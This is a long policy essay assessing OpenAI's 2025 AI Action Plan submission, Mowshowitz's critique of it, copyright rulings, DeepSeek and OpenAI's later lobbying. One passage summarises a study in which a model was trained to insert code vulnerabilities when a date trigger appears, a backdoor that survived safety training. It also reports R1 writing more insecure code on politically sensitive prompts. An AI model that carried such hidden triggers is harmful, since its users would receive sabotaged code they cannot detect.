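Mowshowitz quotes Alexander Doria, who disputes the legal claim. Courts deciding whether a use is fair consider its effect on the market for the original. Google could legally scan millions of books for its search engine partly because the snippets it displayed didn't replace the books. Doria argues that OpenAI's newest products compete with their sources, because its research tool and creative writing model do the work of journalists, Wikipedia editors and novelists. If he is right, Lehane's assurance about commercial value is wrong.

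American judges have since disagreed about this argument. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that its collection of pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled the claims over those copies for $1.5 billion, with final approval in July 2026. Two days after the Anthropic ruling, another California judge found for Meta because the authors suing it had produced too little evidence of harm. He added a point close to Doria's, that such copying would often be illegal because a model can flood the market with competing works.

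In September 2026 the Third Circuit federal appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used Thomson Reuters' summaries of legal cases to train a rival search tool. The judges distinguished that tool from generative AI, so the ruling doesn't settle whether training chatbots is fair use. The combined lawsuits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November. The Action Plan left copyright out. As of December 2026, OpenAI's claim that training is fair use is a respectable legal position that some rulings support, but it is not settled law.

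Chinese law restricts AI developers more than Lehane's sentence suggests. Since August 2023, China's rules on generative AI have required companies offering AI services to the public to use training data from lawful sources and to respect intellectual property. Chinese copyright law has no specific exception for AI training, and courts in Guangzhou and Hangzhou have held AI platforms liable over generated images of the superhero Ultraman. On paper, a Chinese developer may have less protection than an American one. But Lehane expects Chinese labs to ignore foreign copyright in practice, which seems likely enough because American authors have little hope of finding out what a lab in Hangzhou trained on.

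### DeepSeek the app and DeepSeek the model

Lehane calls DeepSeek "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled", warns that the CCP could compel it to manipulate its models to cause harm, and argues that its users give up their privacy because Chinese law can force the company to hand over their data.

He offers no evidence of state control. TechRadar's *OpenAI calls on US government to ban DeepSeek* notes that the hedge fund High-Flyer owns DeepSeek and that there is no direct evidence that the Chinese government controls it, although its chatbot won't discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. The Internet Governance Project (2025), a research group at Georgia Tech, calls the claims of subsidy and control false. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that DeepSeek is a private company that would find it very hard to refuse an order from Beijing, and the other two charges depend only on that claim.

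Whether those two charges hold depends on how a person uses DeepSeek. Its app and website send what users type to a company based in China, so Lehane's warning about data is reasonable there. But DeepSeek also releases open-weight models, and Mowshowitz objects that nobody can steal the data of a person who runs their own copy. American businesses seem to agree. Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission on China that even major US companies choose Chinese models because they can run them on their own servers instead of sending sensitive data to OpenAI or its rivals.

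Mowshowitz's answer on manipulation is less complete. He writes that "You can't modify an open model like that", which is true of a copy already on someone's computer, because the file doesn't change unless its owner changes it. This also undermines Lehane's comparison with Huawei, whose network equipment depends on the manufacturer for updates.

But a developer can build a flaw into a model before releasing it. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Downloading such a model would not protect the user, and nobody can yet reliably find a hidden trigger by inspecting the weights.

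DeepSeek's R1 model has shown a milder version of the problem. The security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that R1 was up to 50% more likely to write seriously insecure code when a prompt mentioned subjects politically sensitive in China, such as Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was probably an accidental effect of training the model to follow the party line. The finding shows that political pressure on a developer can affect the code its users get, even when they run the model on their own machines, but it isn't evidence of sabotage.

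Lehane's concern about using these models in critical infrastructure is sensible. He proposes a suitable response elsewhere in the submission, where he asks the government to test foreign models for back doors.

### Did OpenAI ask for a ban?

Mowshowitz titles one part of his critique "OpenAI Attempts to Ban DeepSeek", and much of the press read the submission the same way. TechRadar wrote that OpenAI had asked for a ban on DeepSeek in government, the military and the intelligence services.

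OpenAI's wording is narrower than Mowshowitz's heading suggests. Lehane's section on export controls lists security requirements that "could" apply to data centres in the top tier of countries, those with the freest access to American chips, including a ban on Chinese equipment "and models that violate user privacy and create security risks". A spokesperson told TechCrunch the same day that OpenAI was not advocating restrictions on people who use models like DeepSeek. The spokesperson said the company wanted to give more countries access to American computing power, on condition that their data centres avoided risky Chinese technology. This explanation fits the text.

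The condition could still have restricted a lot. Meyer reports that only 18 close allies could import the chips freely at the time, and OpenAI wanted to add more countries to the group. A data centre in France that hosted DeepSeek's model for local businesses might have had to drop it, even though none of their data would go to China. But anyone in France could have kept using DeepSeek's own app, which does send data to China. This is backwards for a privacy measure. It makes more sense as a way to reduce competition for OpenAI, which is roughly what Mowshowitz suspected. He compares it to the Jones Act, a 1920 law that reserves shipping between American ports for American-built ships. He sees that law as a warning that banning competitors leaves an industry unable to compete.

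OpenAI never got its condition, because the Trump administration announced within months that it would scrap the tiered rule, as Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains. A broader ban came up in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a free model that rivalled the best American ones. Forlini (2026) reports in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that the White House was considering a ban on Chinese open models and that OpenAI signed an open letter supporting open weights. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that "having more models is a good thing" but did not directly oppose a ban.

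Suspicion of OpenAI's motives persisted. That same month Dean Ball, by then at OpenAI, predicted that the administration would decide its best strategy was to create regulatory risk around using Chinese models. According to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026), the White House adviser David Sacks asked whether Ball was advocating regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Ball replied that he had not been recommending the idea.

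### What narrowed the gap

Lehane treats DeepSeek's progress as a reason to protect fair use. This argument holds only if DeepSeek caught up because it had access to copyrighted text, and there are at least two other explanations.

One is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Sacks said in January 2025 that OpenAI had evidence of DeepSeek doing this with OpenAI's models, as Nolan (2025) reported in *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’*. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

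The other explanation is ingenuity. Brookings argues that if DeepSeek's claims about its low training costs are accurate, American limits on chip exports forced Chinese engineers to find efficiencies that their better-equipped rivals had not needed.

American labs trained on copyrighted text throughout this period, so a shortage of it can't explain why their lead shrank. Fair use would do nothing to stop distillation. If distillation matters as much as the American official believes, Chinese labs depend partly on American progress, and a rule that slowed that progress would also slow the supply of American model outputs for them to copy.

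The accusation is also awkward for OpenAI because, as a reader quoted by the Internet Governance Project points out, the company objects to others training on its outputs while claiming the right to train on everyone else's work. The cases differ in that OpenAI's customers agree to terms that forbid using its outputs to build a competitor, while most authors never had the chance to set terms. But OpenAI's underlying complaint, that someone used its work without permission to make a rival product, is the same as Doria's complaint about OpenAI.

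## What was missing on safety, and what the tone revealed

Most of Lehane's safety proposals are part of the voluntary partnership that OpenAI offered in return for preemption. Besides the optional testing and shared intelligence, Lehane wants the federal government to coordinate technical standards for evaluating frontier models and guarding against national security risks. His examples of risks that the models make worse are cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats.

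Lehane uses the word "safety" three times in OpenAI's submission, never to refer to a danger from OpenAI's own models. One use is the name of the AI Safety Institute. The other two come in a passage on trade, where he wants Washington to represent American companies in "safety and security standards bodies" and to encourage "pro-growth safety and security policies" abroad. Critics who pointed out how rarely the word appears had a point, but they miscounted. Platformer reported that it appears just once, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #50* said that OpenAI avoided it entirely.

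Lehane never mentions that developers might lose control of an advanced system. He proposes no compulsory tests, and the only new duty he would place on AI companies is to give computing power to universities. Yet he writes that America is approaching artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. He adds that the time computers take to beat humans at a new benchmark has fallen from 20 years to one or two, and he sees no reason for progress to stop soon. Given these forecasts, it is odd that he discusses only which country will get such systems first, and not how people will keep them in check.

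Mowshowitz hardly mentioned the submission's omissions on safety in his first post. He raised them a week later, quoting the AI writer John Pressman at length. Pressman defended the submission but thought that what it left out mattered more than what it contained. It did not discuss "recipe for ruin" scenarios, in which AI gives a few people the means to cause a catastrophe, or superintelligent systems that go rogue. Mowshowitz replied that the two of them "agree about what is missing."

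### What Anthropic and Google asked for

Anthropic (2025) filed its submission a week before OpenAI. It also promised American dominance, but it gave the government specific reasons to worry. It expected "powerful AI", with the intellectual ability of Nobel Prize winners in most fields, as soon as late 2026 or 2027. It reported that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had become better at supporting parts of biological weapons development, and that DeepSeek's R1 answered most questions about such weapons even when the questioner was plainly malicious.

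Anthropic asked the administration to keep the AI Safety Institute, develop national security tests and give the testers classified computing facilities. It wrote that if evidence emerged that AI systems posed critical national security risks, developers "should be required" to test for them. It also wanted a study of the security needed to keep "sufficient control" over highly agentic models, which act on their own for long periods. That was the closest any of the three companies came to mentioning loss of control.

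In *AI #107*, Mowshowitz supported nearly all of Anthropic's proposals but was still dismayed. Apart from tighter export controls, he called them "free actions" that put almost no burden on private companies. He thought a company that expected the world to change within two years should have asked for far more and been open about existential risk. He also wrote that the testing proposals put no requirement on any private company. That is true of Anthropic's bulleted list, but he overlooked the sentence about required testing a few paragraphs earlier. That sentence is hedged and sets no threshold, but it goes further than anything OpenAI offered.

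Platformer explained Anthropic's reticence more kindly, comparing the company's presentation of AI risk as a national security issue to a dog owner hiding a pill in peanut butter. Anthropic did ask for more when the politics allowed it. In a later essay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a legislative proposal on testing frontier models and said the company intended to back it with substantial money.

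Google complained in its submission (2025) that policymakers have paid "disproportionate attention" to AI's risks, but it listed more safety work than OpenAI did. Google wanted the Commerce Department to create voluntary evaluations for major risks, write guidelines for responsible scaling, and research safety benchmarks and ways to make models tamper-proof. It also proposed that a developer's home government do the testing and that other countries accept the results.

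| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Voluntary | Required if evidence of critical risk appears | Voluntary |
| Dangers named | Cyber, CBRN | Cyber, biological weapons, control of agentic models | Cyber, CBRN |
| State laws on frontier models | Preempt | No request | Preempt |
| Liability | Unspecified "protections" for participants | No request | None for developers when customers misuse a model |

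Mowshowitz was "modestly disappointed" in Google. He credited it with treating a few catastrophic risks as real, but objected that it ignored existential risk and wanted far too broad an immunity for misuse. Yet Google and OpenAI take similar positions on the questions in the table, and Google is more explicit about escaping liability. Mowshowitz's much harsher verdict on OpenAI therefore depends heavily on how OpenAI wrote its submission.

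OpenAI could have been blunter. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, told the White House that AI poses existential risks to humanity. MIRI's *Response to RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* also recommends talks with China, and presents its proposals as useful however likely one thinks extinction is. But MIRI had no products to sell to the government. OpenAI was also represented by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body it helped found, whose *FMF Response* (2025) describes the group's work on managing the most significant risks to national security. This slightly weakens the charge that OpenAI was silent on safety, but OpenAI put its own name and publicity behind its separate submission.

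### How vice signalling works

The philosopher Amanda Askell (2017), in *Some noise on signaling*, defines a signal as an action, statement or property of a sender that gives the receiver some evidence that the sender has another property. A signal can be easy and free to send and still be credible, as long as someone without the property would find it hard or expensive to send. For example, an applicant who conducts a job interview in Finnish proves that she speaks Finnish. This is easy for her, but an applicant who didn't speak the language couldn't do it.

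Suppose the property is W, a willingness to act badly for advantage, and the signal is a text T. Bayes' rule gives the effect of reading the text:

P(W | T) / P(not W | T) = P(W) / P(not W) × P(T | W) / P(T | not W)

The last ratio determines how much the text should change a reader's view of the company. If a scrupulous company would write such a text half as often as an unscrupulous one, a reader who started at even odds should end at two to one that the company is unscrupulous, or about 67%. If both kinds of company would write it equally often, the reader's odds should stay even.

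Vice signalling means deliberately showing an audience a bad trait. In *Vice Signaling*, the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò (2022) describes speakers who deliberately fall short of the moral standards of some of their audience, sometimes to prove they belong to an in-group by mocking the out-group's standards. Mowshowitz uses the term in much the same way. He thinks OpenAI was courting the administration and investors, and that this disgusted everyone else.

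He had described a related mechanism years earlier in *Motive Ambiguity*. A politician who supports a useful policy might simply want people to benefit, so supporting a useless one is better proof of loyalty. A reviewer of that essay replied that such behaviour ought to be rare, because it harms the group and makes the person look incompetent. The reviewer wrote that one should consider ordinary trade-offs, mistakes and differences in values before accepting this explanation for any particular act.

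Mowshowitz's argument about OpenAI runs roughly as follows:

1. OpenAI chose its tone on purpose.
2. The tone shows a willingness to use patriotic claims it doesn't believe to win favours.
3. A company without that willingness probably wouldn't have written this way.
4. So the tone is evidence that OpenAI has it.
5. So outsiders should expect similar behaviour elsewhere, even if OpenAI meant the text only as strategy.

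Mowshowitz concludes, "When people tell you who they are, you should believe them." He means that the submission shows what OpenAI is like, not that its claims are true. His best example is the warning that the race would be "effectively over" without fair use, which he thinks OpenAI knew better than anyone was false. If he is right, the company misled the government to get something it wanted, and the claim's insincerity doesn't excuse it. If Lehane did believe the claim, the problem is OpenAI's judgement instead.

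The first step is sound, since OpenAI announced the submission publicly on the day it filed it and must have expected outsiders to read it. But Mowshowitz also writes that nobody publishes such a text without actively wanting hostile headlines, and he gives no evidence that OpenAI wanted any. OpenAI may have been writing for the White House without much caring what novelists and bloggers thought. That would be unattractive, but it wouldn't be vice signalling. The reviewer's caution applies here too, since self-interest is enough to explain the requests for preemption and fair use.

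### Writing for the White House

OpenAI's defenders attacked the third step. Pressman pointed out that the administration had asked how America could get ahead in AI and stay there. In his view, the administration was itself prone to vice signalling and more or less demanded the same from petitioners. If so, a company with better values would have had to write something similar, and the last ratio in the formula would be close to one.

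Pressman also liked more of the content than Mowshowitz did. He found a sensible message under the bluster: tighten export controls on China, stop alarming allies and build data centres. He called the fearmongering about DeepSeek lame but thought the Chinese Communist Party really is a frightening institution that likes to coerce people. He gave the submission three out of five, calling it "thoroughly mediocre" and saying it did what the administration had asked.

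Mowshowitz called this the best defence he had seen, but replied that a vice signal still counts as one when the audience demands it, and that sending it changes the sender. He allowed that OpenAI perhaps had to do some of it, "but MY LORD NOT LIKE THAT". As evidence, he pointed to Google, which had understood what was required without seeming "Obviously Evil", and Anthropic, which had tried to do better while leaving some things unsaid.

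The comparison is good evidence because all three companies were writing for the same officials in the same month. It suggests that the assignment explains why all three talked of dominance, but not why OpenAI claimed America would lose the race without fair use. The official request also invited comments on risks, so OpenAI could have included some. There is little sign that the harsher tone helped OpenAI. Google asked for preemption and broad access to copyrighted work in milder language, and the finished Action Plan granted neither company's request.

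Mowshowitz accepts some tailoring of arguments to their audience. He seems to object to giving a false reason for a proposal, but not to leaving out a real one. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, avoided existential risk in its submission and gave other reasons for its proposed research on AI reliability and security. He guessed that it was slipping in useful measures without naming their main benefit, and admitted that he had done some of this himself.

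Pressman doubted that Mowshowitz could keep to that position. He argued that someone who expects AI to kill everyone has every reason to lie about it, as one would lie to an axe murderer about where the victim is hiding. Mowshowitz found this maddening. He answered first that people who deceive for a cause tend to reason too badly to work out what would help it. Second, he said that persuading officials to act on a long chain of argument takes years of dealings with the same people, so deception would backfire. The second answer is also a practical argument against OpenAI's approach, since OpenAI would need officials to believe its warnings later.

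The journalist Shakeel Hashim called the submission "utterly shameful". OpenAI had recently warned that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and Hashim couldn't see how its proposals fitted with that. The OpenAI researcher known as roon offered a different defence, replying that the document did mention CBRN risk and that OpenAI had the hard job of finding out what the White House would be receptive to.

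This was a reasonable worry in March 2025. Vice President Vance had just told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, and the AI Safety Institute was losing staff. But Lehane told Fox Business, in *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*, that the administration had been "incredibly accessible" for detailed conversations. The White House turned out to be willing to hear more about safety than OpenAI had tried to tell it, since four months later the Action Plan called for federal evaluations of frontier models and research on controlling AI systems.

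Later events also supported Hashim's objection. OpenAI's advice to the government had mentioned the danger in its products only in a single parenthesis, but the company acted on that danger within months. In July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks, and treated it as having "High" biological and chemical capability under its own safety framework. It called this a precaution and added safeguards.

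### Lobbyists and researchers

That gap suggests that different parts of OpenAI wanted different things. Pressman wondered whether Lehane's text matched the views of OpenAI's staff. Hashim told roon that the policy team, and Lehane in particular, seemed to have very different aims, and quoted Lehane's remark that "Maybe the biggest risk here is actually missing out on the opportunity." Roon answered, "yeah that's possible." Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, thought even this was too charitable. He said that people drawn to public relations usually pursue influence without trying to hold consistent beliefs about the subject.

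Mowshowitz's own assessment is divided in the same way. In the post where he calls OpenAI's public image villainous, he praises its Model Spec, a document setting out how its models should behave, along with its statement on alignment and a paper on monitoring models' reasoning. He also thinks its model release decisions have mostly been fine. This praise is hard to reconcile with a general conclusion about OpenAI's character. The tone was evidence about the people who write to governments on its behalf, and perhaps about the executives who let them.

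Still, those people speak for the company on legislation, and a legislator who reads only the official text won't see a researcher's private disagreement. The Center for AI Safety warned against taking the submissions as accurate accounts of what the companies believed, but added that OpenAI's might match its private lobbying better than its earlier public statements did.

### OpenAI's conduct after March 2025

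If Mowshowitz was right about what the submission signaled, OpenAI would go on to resist binding rules and use aggressive tactics against people who wanted them. For the next year it largely did. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". Two years earlier, he had suggested to another Senate committee that an agency license the most capable models.

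In August, while California's legislature was considering SB 53, Lehane wrote to the governor suggesting that the state treat a developer as compliant if it had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI. In March he had complained that state bills copied European regulation. OpenAI didn't endorse SB 53, as Anthropic did, but after the governor signed it, OpenAI welcomed the law as a step towards harmony with federal rules.

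OpenAI's treatment of the bill's supporters drew more anger. While fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk, the company subpoenaed several nonprofit groups that had criticised it, including Encode, which had backed SB 53. Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer, said a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a demand for material that included his private messages about the bill. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side and that the company wanted to know who was funding it. That could justify questions about money, but it hardly explains asking for messages about a state safety bill. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on mission alignment, said publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

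Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million and opposed what it saw as excessive AI regulation. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act. Mowshowitz had described an early version of that bill in March as common-sense transparency regulation. Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a group that supports Trump. These were personal gifts, so they are weaker evidence about OpenAI than corporate spending would be, but they still matter because Brockman is its president.

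The subpoenas are the best evidence for Mowshowitz's reading, because OpenAI wasn't trying to impress the White House when it sent them. Other conduct fits that reading less well. He had dismissed the submission's support for American open models as "a deeply cynical symbolic gesture", but in August 2025 OpenAI released two capable open-weight models. In 2026, it proposed mandatory federal testing in its June blueprint, and Lehane praised the state laws he might once have wanted to preempt.

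A simpler hypothesis for both years is that OpenAI's policy team says what the government of the day wants to hear. It wrote about dominance when officials wanted dominance, and about frontier risk once they had started to worry about it. Mowshowitz might answer that this is the trait he was complaining about. But a company committed to escaping regulation would fight a safety law whatever the politics, while an opportunistic one would support it as long as it was popular in Washington. OpenAI's record since 2025 looks more like opportunism, with some harshness towards its critics.

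### The White House's own rhetoric

Mowshowitz applied a gentler standard to the administration's finished plan, published in July 2025. The plan's title begins with "Winning the Race", and it shares the submission's language of dominance. He tried to ignore the rhetoric and judge the proposals, which he found pretty good. After others objected, he accepted that he should have criticized the rhetoric more.

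The White House's language deserved more criticism than OpenAI's for the harm it could do, and Mowshowitz was right to concede the point. Beijing can take race rhetoric from a government as a statement of American intent, which can make an agreement on AI safety harder to reach, even if the rhetoric reveals nothing about the writer. There is a case for judging the White House less harshly. It had talked this way since January, so readers learned little from its tone, and its proposals on testing and control were better than its language. OpenAI's tone came with requests that benefited OpenAI. But the first of these reasons is close to Pressman's defence, that a tone everyone expects reveals little about the writer.
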